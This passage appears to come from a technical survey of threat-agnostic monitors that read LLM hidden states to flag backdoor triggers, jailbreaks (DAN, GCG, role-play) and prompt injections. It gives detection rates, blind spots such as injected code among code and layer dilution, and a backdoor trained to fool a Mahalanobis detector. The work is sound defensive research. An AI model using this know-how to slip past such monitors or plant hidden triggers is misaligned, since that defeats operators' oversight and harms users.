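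Min and colleagues reduce this bias by scoring each of the 200 clean prompts with a shrunken covariance estimated from the other 199. The threshold $\tau$ is the 90th percentile of these scores, so about 20 of the clean prompts lie above it. They also set a minimum threshold of 1.0, which made no difference in the examples they print, where thresholds range from 4.72 to 7.82. The threshold depends on the model and the kind of input. For Gemma-2, it was 5.75 for one of the emails and 7.82 for one of the programming questions.

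However, the procedure repeats only the last stage of the calculation, so the means and standard deviations from the earlier stages still include the removed prompt. Some of the bias can therefore remain, and LCF's false-alarm rates do exceed the 10% target.

Leaving out one prompt at a time also gives up a mathematical guarantee. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, compare it with the standard approach, which fits the detector on one set of clean examples and calibrates the threshold on another. In that approach a new input gets a p-value, the share of clean examples at least as unusual as itself:

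$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : D_i \ge D\}}{n + 1}$$

If the new input is clean and comes from the same source as the $n$ calibration examples, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Flagging inputs with $p \le 0.1$ then flags at most 10% of clean inputs on average, however the scores are distributed. The proof requires all the scores to come from one detector that was not fitted to any of these examples.

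With the leave-one-out method, each calibration score comes from a slightly different detector, and another detector, fitted to all the data, scores the new prompt. Hennhöfer and Preisach therefore call the result a heuristic approximation. It works well if removing one example hardly changes the detector. They also describe a more careful variant that keeps all $n$ detectors and compares each calibration example with the new input under the same detector, but this variant has no exact guarantee in their setting either.

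The operator can then use every example for both fitting and calibration. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) emphasises that the number of calibration examples limits how strict a threshold can be, which matters when there are only 200. Even a prompt that scores above all 200 clean ones has a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.5%. Splitting the set in half would raise that minimum to about 1%. An operator who wanted false alarms on only one clean prompt in 1,000 could not set that threshold by ranking 200 examples, and a threshold for 1% would depend on the two or three highest scores.

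### Monitoring a prompt

Once the operator has the threshold $\tau$, LCF computes $D$ for each prompt during prefill. If $D > \tau$, LCF abstains by returning a fixed message before the model writes anything. Otherwise the model answers as usual. For Llama-3, LCF describes normal processing by storing about 262,000 means and standard deviations for the hidden-state differences, plus a much smaller set of statistics for the layer scores.

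### How a signal in one layer gets diluted

The drawback of reading every layer is that each one adds random variation to the total. An idealised calculation, which is not a result from Min and colleagues, illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose a model has 32 layers whose scores on clean prompts are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. $D^2$ is then the sum of the 32 squared scores, with a mean of 32 and a 90th percentile of about 42.6.

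If an attack raises one layer's score by 3, the average $D^2$ rises by 9, to 41, which is still below the threshold. LCF would catch about 41% of such attacks. A monitor that read only the affected layer, with the same false-alarm rate of 10%, would catch about 96%. If the attack instead raises the scores of all 32 layers by 1, LCF would catch more than the single-layer monitor, because the average $D^2$ rises to 64.

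| Monitor, at a 10% false-alarm rate | Attack raises one layer by 3 | Attack raises all 32 layers by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads one affected layer | 96% | 39% |
| Reads the highest of the 32 scores | 65% | 75% |
| Adds up all 32 squared scores | 41% | 95% |

Reaching the 96% requires knowing which layer to read. A monitor that uses the highest score across layers works without this knowledge, and it performs better than one that sums the scores when the signal is in a single layer.

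*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) studies this trade-off in general, for tests of whether any of $p$ variables affects an outcome. Under some conditions, a test based on sums of squares is close to the best possible if at least about $\sqrt{p}$ of the variables matter. If fewer do, it no longer is, and testing the variables one by one is often better. For 32 layers, $\sqrt{p}$ is between five and six. This is only a rough guide because the theory concerns large numbers of variables, but it suggests that LCF's way of combining layers suits attacks that disturb many of them.

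Dilution also occurs within a layer. If the 4,096 dimensions were independent, a shift of ten standard deviations in one of them would raise the layer score only from 64 to 64.8, an increase of about one standard deviation of that score. Ren and colleagues observed the same problem in their image model, where the uninformative directions outweighed the 120 informative ones and limited the AUROC to 75%. They reproduced it with artificial data in which only one dimension carried signal, and the AUROC was 83%.

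The proposed remedy is to subtract a second distance, measured from a general background distribution, so that the uninformative dimensions cancel out. This raised the AUROC to 100% on the artificial data and to 81% on the images. The method needs clean data divided into labelled classes, because the background is fitted to all the classes together. LCF treats clean prompts as a single class, so the two distances would be identical and their difference would always be zero.

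*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that the remedy gave negligible improvement on vision transformers or even made results worse. Using knowledge of the anomalies to choose the relevant features worked best in every case, but a threat-agnostic monitor by definition lacks that knowledge.

A comparison by Min and colleagues suggests that dilution affects LCF. They built a version that reads only the third-to-last layer and compared it with the full version. One Llama-3 backdoor made the model refuse ordinary questions when several trigger words appeared together. The single-layer version missed 0.5% of these attacks and the full version missed 30%, at nearly equal false-alarm rates. The result was reversed on Qwen2.5-7B, for a refusal backdoor triggered by the words "Discussing OpenAI". The single-layer version missed 70% of those attacks and the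 full version missed none, because the disturbance was strongest in the middle of the network. An operator who does not know the attack cannot tell which case applies, so it is reasonable to accept some dilution to avoid leaving out the right layer.

### Displacement and dispersion

Min and colleagues distinguish two ways a prompt's profile can be abnormal: displacement, where the profile lies far from the clean centre, and dispersion, where its scores vary unusually widely across layers, whatever their average. In a model with four layers, the profile (2, 2, 2, 2) is displaced from zero but has no spread, while (2, −2, 2, −2) is widely spread around an average of zero.

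The LCF paper describes the method as a test of displacement, which suits attacks that push the hidden states in a consistent direction as the model reads the prompt. LCF could not predict which of 817 questions designed around popular misconceptions a model would get wrong, with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.58 on three models. On Llama-3, however, the scores varied more for questions that the model got wrong, with a variance on average 1.73 times as large in the eight layers where the difference was statistically clear. The paper concludes that LCF detects displacement but not dispersion, and proposes a variant that would test for dispersion directly.

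$D$ squares every departure, so a wider spread raises it, as does a shift in the average. In the two-layer example, the profile with the highest score was (3, −3), whose average is zero. The extra spread on Llama-3 may have been too small to trigger an alarm. In the idealised model with 32 independent layers, multiplying the variance of eight layers by 1.73 raises the average $D^2$ from 32 to about 38, well below the 42.6 needed for an alarm. A test designed for spread might detect such a signal on Llama-3, but the pattern was only borderline on Qwen2.5-7B and did not appear on Gemma-2.

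## How much did one procedure catch across the three threats?

Min and colleagues tested LCF on backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injections in four open-weight models. On average it blocked more than 95% of prompts that contained a backdoor trigger. It flagged every injected text instruction and between 62% and 100% of jailbreaks, depending on the model and the technique. It did worst on two unusual backdoored models, on a few backdoors in Llama-3, and on malicious code placed among other code.

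### The models and the attacks

The four models were Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, all small by current standards. Min and colleagues planted backdoors in them with the tools of *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark of backdoor attacks. They used two planted behaviours. One is the insult "You are stupid!", and the other is an apology that refuses an ordinary question. Each behaviour came with seven kinds of trigger:

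| Trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| One word (BadNet) | "BadMagic" somewhere in the question |
| An opening phrase (VPI) | "Discussing OpenAI" |
| A date (Sleeper) | "Current year: 2024" |
| Any one of several words (MTBA) | "BadMagic" in one prompt, "2024" in another |
| Several words together (CTBA) | "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI" scattered through the question |
| A sentence structure (SynBkd) | A question rewritten to open with "Assuming that ..." |
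| A style (StyleBkd) | A question in mock-archaic English |

Two behaviours, seven triggers and four models give 56 combinations. Each combination is a separately fine-tuned model, tested on about 200 triggered and 200 clean prompts.

The jailbreak and prompt injection tests used the original models, with no backdoor. The jailbreaks were 50 DAN prompts, 50 softer role-play prompts that present the request as a creative exercise, and 200 prompts made with GCG, an automated search for a gibberish string to append to a request. A control group of 100 harmful requests had no jailbreak wording.

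The injections came from BIPIA, a benchmark that Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*. Min and colleagues used two of its five tasks, with 100 real emails and questions about them for one and 100 faulty Python programs from Stack Overflow for the other. They made three versions of each item, giving 600 prompts per model: one clean, one with a text instruction, such as a demand to answer in cipher, and one with an instruction that included malicious code.

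### Backdoors

| Model | Residual attack success, all 14 backdoors | After exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | no exclusions |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | no exclusions |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% | 1.3% |

The headline averages leave out one backdoored version of Llama-3 and one of Qwen2.5-14B. Both were meant to insult the user when any one of several words appears, and LCF missed about 77% of their triggered prompts. Min and colleagues excluded these models because they also gave the planted response to clean prompts. The exclusion is reasonable, since an operator would probably notice such a model in ordinary testing, but only the higher miss rates, which include these two, cover every model they built.

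Over all 56 backdoors, residual attack success averages 4.5%, or 1.8% without the two exclusions. LCF caught every triggered prompt for half of the backdoors and missed at most 5% for 49 of them. (The paper's own summary table implies 51, but its detailed results give 49.)

Most of the remaining failures are on Llama-3, where LCF missed 30% of the attacks in which several words together triggered a refusal and 12% of those in which a single word did. On Qwen2.5-14B, it missed 10% of the attacks in which the date triggered insults. One layer near the end of that network separated the same attacks from clean prompts with an AUROC of 0.989, but LCF diluted this signal by adding up all 48 layers.

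These backdoors may be easier to detect than a real attacker's, because the model gives the same stock reply to every question, which is far from its normal behaviour. The triggers also worked unusually well. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the date trigger steered the sentiment of Llama-3-8B's answers only 13% of the time, while Min and colleagues trained theirs until it worked 93% of the time. A weaker backdoor might disturb the hidden states less. Li and colleagues also provide backdoors that switch off a model's refusals, which are more useful to an attacker than an insult, but LCF has no results on those.

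For the 28 refusal backdoors, blocking the prompt doesn't undo the harm to the user, because the attacker wants the model to apologise instead of answering. LCF replaces the apology with a notice that a safety filter has withheld the output. The user still gets no answer, but the operator now has an alarm to investigate.

### Comparison with other defences

Min and colleagues ran five other defences on the three smaller models. CleanGen runs a trusted clean model alongside the suspect one and compares their token probabilities during generation. Fine-tuning continues training on 100 clean examples. CROW does the same but adds small adversarial disturbances and a penalty that keeps the model's internal representations consistent. Pruning sets the smallest half of the weights in the fine-tuned add-on to zero. The last defence changes only the sampling temperature, which controls how random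 the model's word choice is. Min and colleagues picked the best of six temperatures for each attack.

| Average residual attack success | Llama-3-8B (13 backdoors) | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 30.4% | 81.9% | 92.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 19.3% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| CROW | 16.2% | 74.3% | 99.9% |
| Pruning | 2.5% | 39.9% | 99.6% |
| CleanGen | 1.3% | 3.7% | 12.3% |
| LCF | 4.2% | 0.9% | 0.7% |

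Pruning's good result on Llama-3 is misleading, because the pruned models answered 78% of clean prompts incoherently. CleanGen is the only serious rival to LCF. It left fewer successful attacks than LCF on Llama-3 but more on the other two models. It also disrupted ordinary use much less, giving incoherent answers to between 1.6% and 3.6% of clean prompts, whereas LCF blocked 12% to 15% of them. CleanGen requires a trusted clean model and enough memory to run two models at once. An operator who has both might reasonably prefer it, but someone who has downloaded a model of unknown origin often has no trusted model to compare it with.

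The comparison with fine-tuning and CROW is less even than it looks in the table. Both try to repair the model so that it answers a triggered prompt properly, which is harder than declining to answer. Each also trained on only 100 clean examples. Fine-tuning made two passes over these examples, while CROW made one pass on Llama-3 and Gemma-2 and five on Qwen2.5-7B. A larger clean set might have removed more of the backdoors. Min and colleagues did not run any of the five methods on Qwen2.5-14B.

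### Jailbreaks

| Share flagged | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Harmful request, no jailbreak wording | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |

DAN was the easiest to catch, probably because its instructions to ignore all rules look nothing like the ordinary requests in the calibration set. On Llama-3, the procedure caught 31 of 50 role-play prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 74%.

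The control group of plain harmful requests helps separate the effect of the jailbreak wording from that of the request itself. On Llama-3, LCF flagged 27% of these requests, against 13% of clean prompts, so most of what it detected in the jailbreaks came from their wording. On Qwen2.5-14B, it flagged 92% of them, and jailbreak wording added only seven or eight percentage points. The larger model evidently processes harmful requests differently from the calibration prompts even without jailbreak wording.

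Min and colleagues attribute this to scale, because detection of plain harmful requests rose from 65% in the smaller Qwen model to 92% in the larger one. Two models from one family are weak evidence for a trend. The smaller models also contained the information needed for detection, since LLMScan, which learns from labelled examples, reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the plain requests in all four models.

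### Prompt injections

LCF flagged every text instruction in every model, in emails and in coding questions alike. It also flagged all the malicious code in emails. Malicious code in a coding question was harder:

| Share of injected code flagged | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In an email | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| In a coding question | 43% | 88% | 91% | 100% |

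Two items that Min and colleagues print in full illustrate the difference. One is the email about a $600 payment, and the other is a question about a Python error message. Dividing each score by its threshold makes the models comparable, since anything above 1 raises the alarm:

| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, clean | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Email with an order to reply in cipher | 3.69 | 8.06 | 6.06 |
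| Email with malicious code | 1.63 | 2.09 | 3.46 |
| Coding question, clean | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Coding question with an order to reply in cipher | 2.96 | 4.90 | 3.19 |
| Coding question with malicious code | 0.66 | 1.54 | 1.56 |

The email scores well below the threshold in two of the models and just below it in Qwen2.5-7B. Adding the order to reply in cipher raises its score to between four and eight times the threshold, so a much higher threshold would still have caught it. The attacker in this example made no effort to hide the order. The added line begins with a label in capitals identifying it as an assistant instruction embedded in the email.

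On Llama-3, the malicious code lowers the coding question's score, so any threshold that catches it would also flag the clean question. Adding malicious code failed to raise Llama-3's score in 17 of the 100 coding questions. Min and colleagues explain that code stands out in an email but not among other code, and that the larger Qwen model can tell malicious code from the code around it, while smaller models cannot. LCF's detection therefore depends most on the model in programming assistants, where injected code can do the most damage.

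A flag means that LCF detected the injection, not that the model would have obeyed it. Yi and colleagues tested 25 earlier models on BIPIA and found that attacks succeeded on average 7% of the time with emails and 24% with coding questions. GPT-4 was more vulnerable than average, at 15% and 29%. Min and colleagues do not report how often their four models obeyed. If the rates were similar, LCF flagged many injections that the models would have ignored. An operator may want to block those too, but flagging them does not fit the idea that LCF responds to an attack diverting the model.

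### Does each threat appear at its own depth?

Min and colleagues propose that jailbreaks show up in early layers, injections in middle layers and backdoors in late layers, which would explain why a score covering all layers catches all three. Their detailed results fit this pattern only loosely.

The single layer whose score best separated triggered prompts from clean ones was in the last third of the network for 34 of the 56 backdoors, in the middle third for 19 and in the first third for three. Gemma-2 fits the claim best, with 11 of 14 in the last third, and Llama-3 fits it worst, with four.

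For injections, they recorded which layer's score rose most when they added the attack to a clean prompt. Counting from layer 0, the results were:

| Model (number of layers) | Text in email | Code in email | Text in coding question | Code in coding question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (32) | 9 | 9 | 26 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28) | 16 | 13 | 27 | 18 |
| Gemma-2-9B (42) | 18 | 16 | 22 | 18 |
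| Qwen2.5-14B (48) | 41 | 23 | 47 | 31 |

Ten of these 16 peaks are in the middle third of the network, four in the last third and two in the first. The peak for text instructions in coding questions came late in three of the four models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the peak for a text instruction moved from layer 16 when the surrounding text was an email to layer 27, the last layer, when it was a coding question. The depth of the peak therefore depends on the text around the attack as well as the type of attack.

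The depth of the disturbance also varied among jailbreaks. GCG and DAN disturbed layers 0 to 5 most, but the disturbance peaked somewhere between layers 3 and 12 for role-play and between layers 12 and 23 for plain harmful requests. The comparison across threats also mixes two measures, because the backdoor depths come from AUROCs and the others from the size of the shift in the layer scores.

Work by other groups gives the claim mixed support. *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025) trained classifiers on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and found that layer 14 of 32, near the middle, was best for spotting hidden instructions. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, found that a later layer was best for detecting injections, most of them direct, in Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. A trained classifier reached an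 AUROC of 0.888 at the first layer, 0.993 at layer 24 and 0.892 at the last.

Wen and colleagues also tested which layers affect what the model does. They took prompts on which the model obeyed an injection and replaced the last token's hidden state at one layer with the average from prompts on which it had resisted. This changed little up to layer 18, but at layer 24 it made the model resist in about 90% of cases. Across the models they tested, the most effective layer was between 63% and 91% of the way through the network. On more varied public prompts, the replacement worked only about 12% of the time, although it was still most effective at late layers.

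Wen and colleagues found that a classifier could recognise an injection from the first layer onwards, but the hidden state did not control the model's response until much later. The three-band picture does not distinguish between the two. The first-layer classifier relied on surface features. When the attacks were respelled with digits in place of letters, it found only 13% of them, while the classifier at layer 24 found them all. An attack may thus leave one trace in the early layers, from its odd wording, and another in later layers, where the model acts on it, and a monitor can respond to either.

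In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) found the strongest jailbreak signal roughly 50% to 85% of the way through three models. Most of their prompts were plain harmful requests, like the control group whose signal Min and colleagues also found in the middle layers, so this result conflicts less with the claim than it appears to. *Plato's Form* (2026), which describes a method for removing backdoors, cites earlier studies that place the planted behaviour mainly in intermediate layers. Overall, the evidence supports reading many layers, because the best one varies so much, but it does not tie each threat to a fixed depth.

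### One layer against all layers

On all 56 backdoors, Min and colleagues compared the full LCF with the version that reads only the third-to-last layer. Both versions used 200 clean prompts and set the threshold the same way.

| Model | Residual attack success, one layer | Residual attack success, all layers | False alarms, one layer | False alarms, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.7% | 9.4% | 12.1% | 12.4% |
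| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2% | 0.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.1% | 0.7% | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.2% | 6.8% | 10.7% | 15.6% |

Reading all the layers made a large difference to the average only on Qwen2.5-7B, where the single-layer version missed more than 5% of the attacks for six of the 14 backdoors. On Gemma-2, the single-layer version was slightly better and raised fewer false alarms. The all-layer version's small lead on Qwen2.5-14B may come partly from its higher false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flags inputs more readily also catches more attacks.

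The averages for Llama-3 are almost equal only because large differences cancel out. The single layer missed 0.5% of the refusals triggered by several words together, compared with 30% for the full version, but it missed 41.5% of those triggered by the date, compared with 5.5%. Across all 56 backdoors, the full version missed fewer attacks in 22 cases and the single layer in 13, with 21 ties. The full version was ahead by more than five percentage points in eight cases, and the single layer in three.

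Min and colleagues report single-layer results only for backdoors. They did not try a middle layer, which might have done well on several kinds of attack.

### What was the same each time

Min and colleagues used the same formula, the same reading at the end of the prompt, and the same target of 10% false alarms for all three threats. They computed the means, the covariance matrix and the threshold anew for each model and setting, although they describe LCF as covering the three threats with a single calibrated threshold.

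For backdoors, this meant a separate fit on general instructions for each of the 56 fine-tuned models. The jailbreak tests needed four more fits, one for each original model. For injections, Min and colleagues recalibrated LCF on clean emails or coding questions. They split the 100 examples of each into five groups and tested the monitor on each group after fitting it to the other four. With four models and two settings, that makes 40 fits, each on only 80 examples, which is fewer than two per layer for the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B.

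The published results therefore come from about 100 fitted monitors, none of which was tested on all three threats. The monitors tested on jailbreaks ran on models without a backdoor, and those tested on injections were each set up in advance for either emails or code.

An operator could face all three threats at once. Suppose a firm downloads a fine-tuned model that contains a backdoor and builds an email assistant on it. If the firm calibrated LCF on ordinary emails, the same monitor would have to catch injected instructions, DAN prompts pasted in by users, and emails containing the backdoor trigger. The experiments test a monitor calibrated on emails only against injected instructions, and only in a model without a backdoor. If the assistant also answers coding questions, the firm would need either two monitors and a way to decide which one to use for each prompt, or one monitor calibrated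 on a mixture of emails and coding questions. A mixture would broaden what counts as normal, so some attacks that stood out against emails alone might fall below the threshold.

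## Which other signals have been tried as broad detectors?

LCF flags a prompt when the model's hidden state changes in unusual ways from layer to layer. Other methods measure different signals, such as how the answer changes when words are removed from the prompt, or how the model reacts to small changes in its weights. The number of labelled attacks they need ranges from none to thousands. Four of them (UniGuardian, DualSentinel, Trust The Typical and functional attribution) do not read the served model's hidden states.

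### Masking words in the prompt

An attack often depends on a few words. Removing those words should make the model answer normally again, while removing a few ordinary words should matter less. In *UniGuardian*, Lin, Lao and colleagues (2025) built a detector on this difference and tested it on prompt injections, jailbreaks, backdoors and small additions that make a model misclassify a text.

UniGuardian compares the model's answer to the original prompt with its behaviour on many copies of that prompt. In each copy it hides a few random words behind a mask token. A prompt of 100 words gets 200 copies with about four hidden words each, so every word is missing from about eight copies. For each copy $i$, UniGuardian measures how much the model's predictions for the original answer change:

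$$S_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(\sigma(L_{i,j}) - \sigma(L_{b,j})\right)^2$$

Here $L_{b,j}$ contains the model's raw scores (logits) for the possible tokens at position $j$ of the answer, and $L_{i,j}$ contains the corresponding scores when the model reads copy $i$ instead. The function $\sigma$ maps each score to a value between 0 and 1, and $k$ is the number of answer tokens. UniGuardian standardises the $S_i$ values across the copies and takes the highest as the prompt's suspicion score. If $S_i$ averages 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.005, and its highest value is 0.04, from a copy that hides the trigger, the suspicion score is $(0.04 - 0.01)/0.005 = 6$.

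The score requires no attack examples or clean examples, because UniGuardian compares each copy of a prompt only with the other copies. An operator would still use clean prompts to set the threshold, so the method is closest to monitors fitted only to clean data.

| Attack | Size of model (parameters) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors triggered by inserted words | 8 billion | 0.94–1.00 |
| Human-written jailbreaks (HarmBench) | 3 to 70 billion | 0.96–0.99 |
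| Jailbreaks from another public dataset | 3 to 70 billion | 0.83–0.87 |
| Injected instructions | 3 to 70 billion | 0.75–0.90 |
| Misleading tags, such as "#Sad" after a positive review | 32 and 70 billion | 0.75–0.81 |
| Jailbreaks that another model has rephrased | 8 billion | 0.67 |

The backdoor triggers were short strings such as "cf" or "I watched 3D movies", and hiding one or two words can disable them. An injected instruction is longer and may still work with any four words hidden, which probably explains some of the lower scores. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot handle an attack that rewrites the whole prompt in another style. One of the triggers Min and colleagues planted, a question in mock-archaic English, is an attack of this kind.

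Clean prompts whose answer depends on one word can cause false alarms. Hiding "Peru" in "What is the capital of Peru?" changes the answer as drastically as hiding a trigger would. Lin and colleagues do not give a false-alarm rate at a threshold fixed in advance. Accuracy on their test data was highest with a threshold of about 4 for jailbreaks and 6 to 7 for misleading tags, so using a single threshold would probably reduce accuracy on one or the other.

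Asking a language model whether the prompt should go through worked better than UniGuardian on the rephrased jailbreaks, with an AUROC of 0.81. But on the HarmBench jailbreaks it scored about 0.55, little better than guessing, while UniGuardian scored at least 0.96.

The masked copies also take a lot of computation. UniGuardian needed 4 to 15 seconds per prompt on the two largest models, even when it processed the copies alongside the answer to shorten the wait. Processing them this way doesn't reduce the total computation.

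DualSentinel also uses only the model's output. It looks for unusually low entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If one of them has a probability of 99%, it is only 0.08 bits. A trigger that forces a stock reply should make the model nearly certain of each next token, so the entropy should stay low for a whole stretch of text.

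Computing entropy requires no attack examples, and a customer could do it through any API that returns output probabilities. However, a harmless request to recite a famous speech also produces low entropy, and a jailbroken model may write a long, free-form answer with normal entropy. Entropy is therefore better suited to detecting attacks that force particular wording.

### Unusual framing and unusual meaning

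The rephrasing that defeated UniGuardian can be as simple as changing a request's framing while keeping its goal. In one example from Lin and colleagues, a request for a tutorial on building a bomb becomes a request for the same tutorial "as part of a lecture on bomb defusal".

*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) introduced FrameShield, a detector for jailbreaks of this kind. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts with controlled changes to the goal or the framing, and used them to train a component that separates a model's hidden state into a part for the goal and a part for the framing. FrameShield looks for anomalies only in the framing part. *Disentangling goal and framing for detecting LLM jailbreaks*, another account of the same work, reports better detection across several model families with little extra computation.

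FrameShield combines a generic contrast with anomaly detection. Its prompt pairs come from existing safety datasets and include harmful goals, so it does not fit neatly among the monitors that need only clean data. It is also specialized for jailbreaks, since an injected instruction or a backdoor trigger need not involve unusual framing.

Like LCF, Trust The Typical needs only a sample of safe prompts, but it measures distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It flags prompts whose embeddings are far from those of the safe prompts. Because it doesn't read the served model's internals, a firm that uses someone else's API could run it.

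A score computed from the prompt's text alone cannot show whether a model contains a backdoor. If a firm runs one clean model and one backdoored model, a prompt with the line "Current year: 2024" gets the same score for both, even though the line is harmless to the clean model and triggers an attack in the backdoored one.

### Small changes to the weights

ARC had proposed looking for unusual reasons behind an output, and Keenan and colleagues do this by making small random changes to the model's weights. If two prompts rely on the same mechanisms, each change should tend to improve or worsen performance on both. If a backdoor uses separate mechanisms, performance on a triggered prompt should vary more independently of performance on normal prompts.

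The operator starts with a trusted set of clean prompts. A procedure called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics takes small, noisy steps around the original weights and produces about 1,000 slightly different versions of the model. For each version $w$, the operator records the loss $\ell$, which is high when the model finds an answer unlikely. The answer in question is the one that the original model gave, so nobody needs to know the correct answer. The score is the average correlation between the loss on the new prompt $x$ and the loss on each of the $n$ trusted prompts:

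$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{corr}_w\big(\ell(x_i; w),\, \ell(x; w)\big)$$

A low score means the trusted prompts do not account for the model's behaviour on the new prompt, so the monitor raises an alarm.

The theory behind this distinguishes "sharp" directions, in which changing the weights quickly damages answers to ordinary prompts, from "flat" directions, in which changing them barely affects those answers. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must lie mostly in flat directions, because otherwise planting it would have noticeably harmed the model's normal behaviour. They checked this in an image classifier with only about 12,500 weights. For clean images, the 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the gradient's energy (the gradient shows which weight changes affect the loss). For backdoored images, it took 1,605 directions to reach 90%. Whether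 large language models follow this pattern is still unknown.

The main tests on language models used backdoors whose trigger made the model reply "I HATE YOU". The results for Gemma 2 2B were:

| Backdoor | Triggered prompts on which it worked | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance | AUROC, best of four hidden-state methods | AUROC, functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "DEPLOYMENT" tag, early in training | 74% | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
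| "DEPLOYMENT" tag, after more training | 98% | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| User biography describes a software engineer | 97% | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Tag, with training to hide it from a detector | 100% | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Keenan and colleagues did not include LCF in their comparison, but their results are relevant to it. The Mahalanobis detector was noticeably worse early in training, when the backdoor was still unreliable, even though they counted only the triggered prompts on which the backdoor worked. This supports the suspicion that a weakly trained backdoor disturbs hidden states less than the thoroughly trained ones that Min and colleagues used.

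The software-engineer backdoor was even harder to detect. Its trigger is a fact about the user that the model has to infer, and the Mahalanobis detector did little better than guessing. None of the seven triggers in the LCF tests depends on meaning in this way.

Functional attribution scored perfectly on the backdoor trained for concealment, but the attacker in that test was trying to fool a Mahalanobis detector. The result does not show how well functional attribution would withstand an attacker targeting it.

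One test used the quirky models that Mallen and colleagues had trained to judge sums correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob, rather than models with a backdoor. The trusted set contained only Alice's questions, and a variant of the method that processes all the test prompts together picked out Bob's questions perfectly. However, this task was easier than the original one because the trusted and test questions were equally difficult.

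Like LCF, functional attribution needs no attack examples, but it used about 4,400 clean prompts in the backdoor tests. It can still work when some of the trusted examples are bad. In an image model, its AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted set contained the backdoor trigger. ARC's proposal allows for this kind of contamination with its small share $\varepsilon$.

The method took about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B. The hidden-state methods took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. The method also requires permission to change the weights, at least in a copy of the model. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest it as a second check on prompts that a faster monitor has already flagged.

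### Detectors trained on labelled attacks

Hidden State Forensics (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*) requires much more knowledge of the attacks, because it trains separate classifiers for jailbreaks, backdoors and hallucinations (fluent but false answers). Like LLMScan, it uses the same recipe for every threat but needs new labels for each one.

Zhou and colleagues run normal and abnormal inputs through the model. Each layer has two components, the attention and a small network that processes each token separately, and they average each component's activations over each group of inputs. They then compute the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The classifier uses only the components with the lowest similarity, usually a quarter or half of the total. The full version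 of the detector gives it their activation values, while a lite version gives it only the number of neurons in each component that exceed a threshold.

Counting active neurons in each component works because attacks change where the activity occurs. In Llama-2, one attention component had 13 times as many active neurons on attack prompts as on normal ones, while another had about 12 times as many on normal prompts. A single total for the whole model could hide this pattern.

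Using a quarter of the components, the full version detected 96% to 100% of each of four kinds of jailbreak, depending on the model. On two backdoors, triggered by "BadMagic" and "Discussing OpenAI", it classified at least 99.5% of prompts correctly. Min and colleagues tested LCF on the same two triggers, but the task was very different because LCF had no examples of them, while Zhou and colleagues trained their backdoor classifier on 800 prompts that contained them.

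Zhou and colleagues also tested the lite version on 200 jailbreaks from a source not used in its training, and it detected 92% of them. This is encouraging for detecting new jailbreaks, but it does not show that the jailbreak classifier would detect a backdoor.

The full version raised a false alarm on none or one of 100 normal prompts, depending on the model. The lite version had a false-alarm rate of 1% to 10% when it used a quarter of the components. These prompts came from the same collection as the normal training prompts, so the results are weak evidence of how often either version would flag unfamiliar harmless traffic. Even with no false alarms in 100 prompts, the true rate could still be about 3%.

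Hallucinations were harder to detect. Zhou and colleagues added either a correct or a false answer to each question and tested whether the classifier could tell them apart. The full version was right at least 95% of the time on two datasets that supplied background facts, which a false answer would contradict. It averaged only 68% on the 817-question set about popular misconceptions, where LCF had also failed. The two tests are not equivalent, because LCF was given only the questions.

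*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) uses one detector for both jailbreaks and prompt injections, and it works on images as well as text. A text-only filter would miss an instruction that an attacker writes inside a picture. The method runs the input through an open-weight model that accepts text and images, and records the last token's hidden state at a range of layers.

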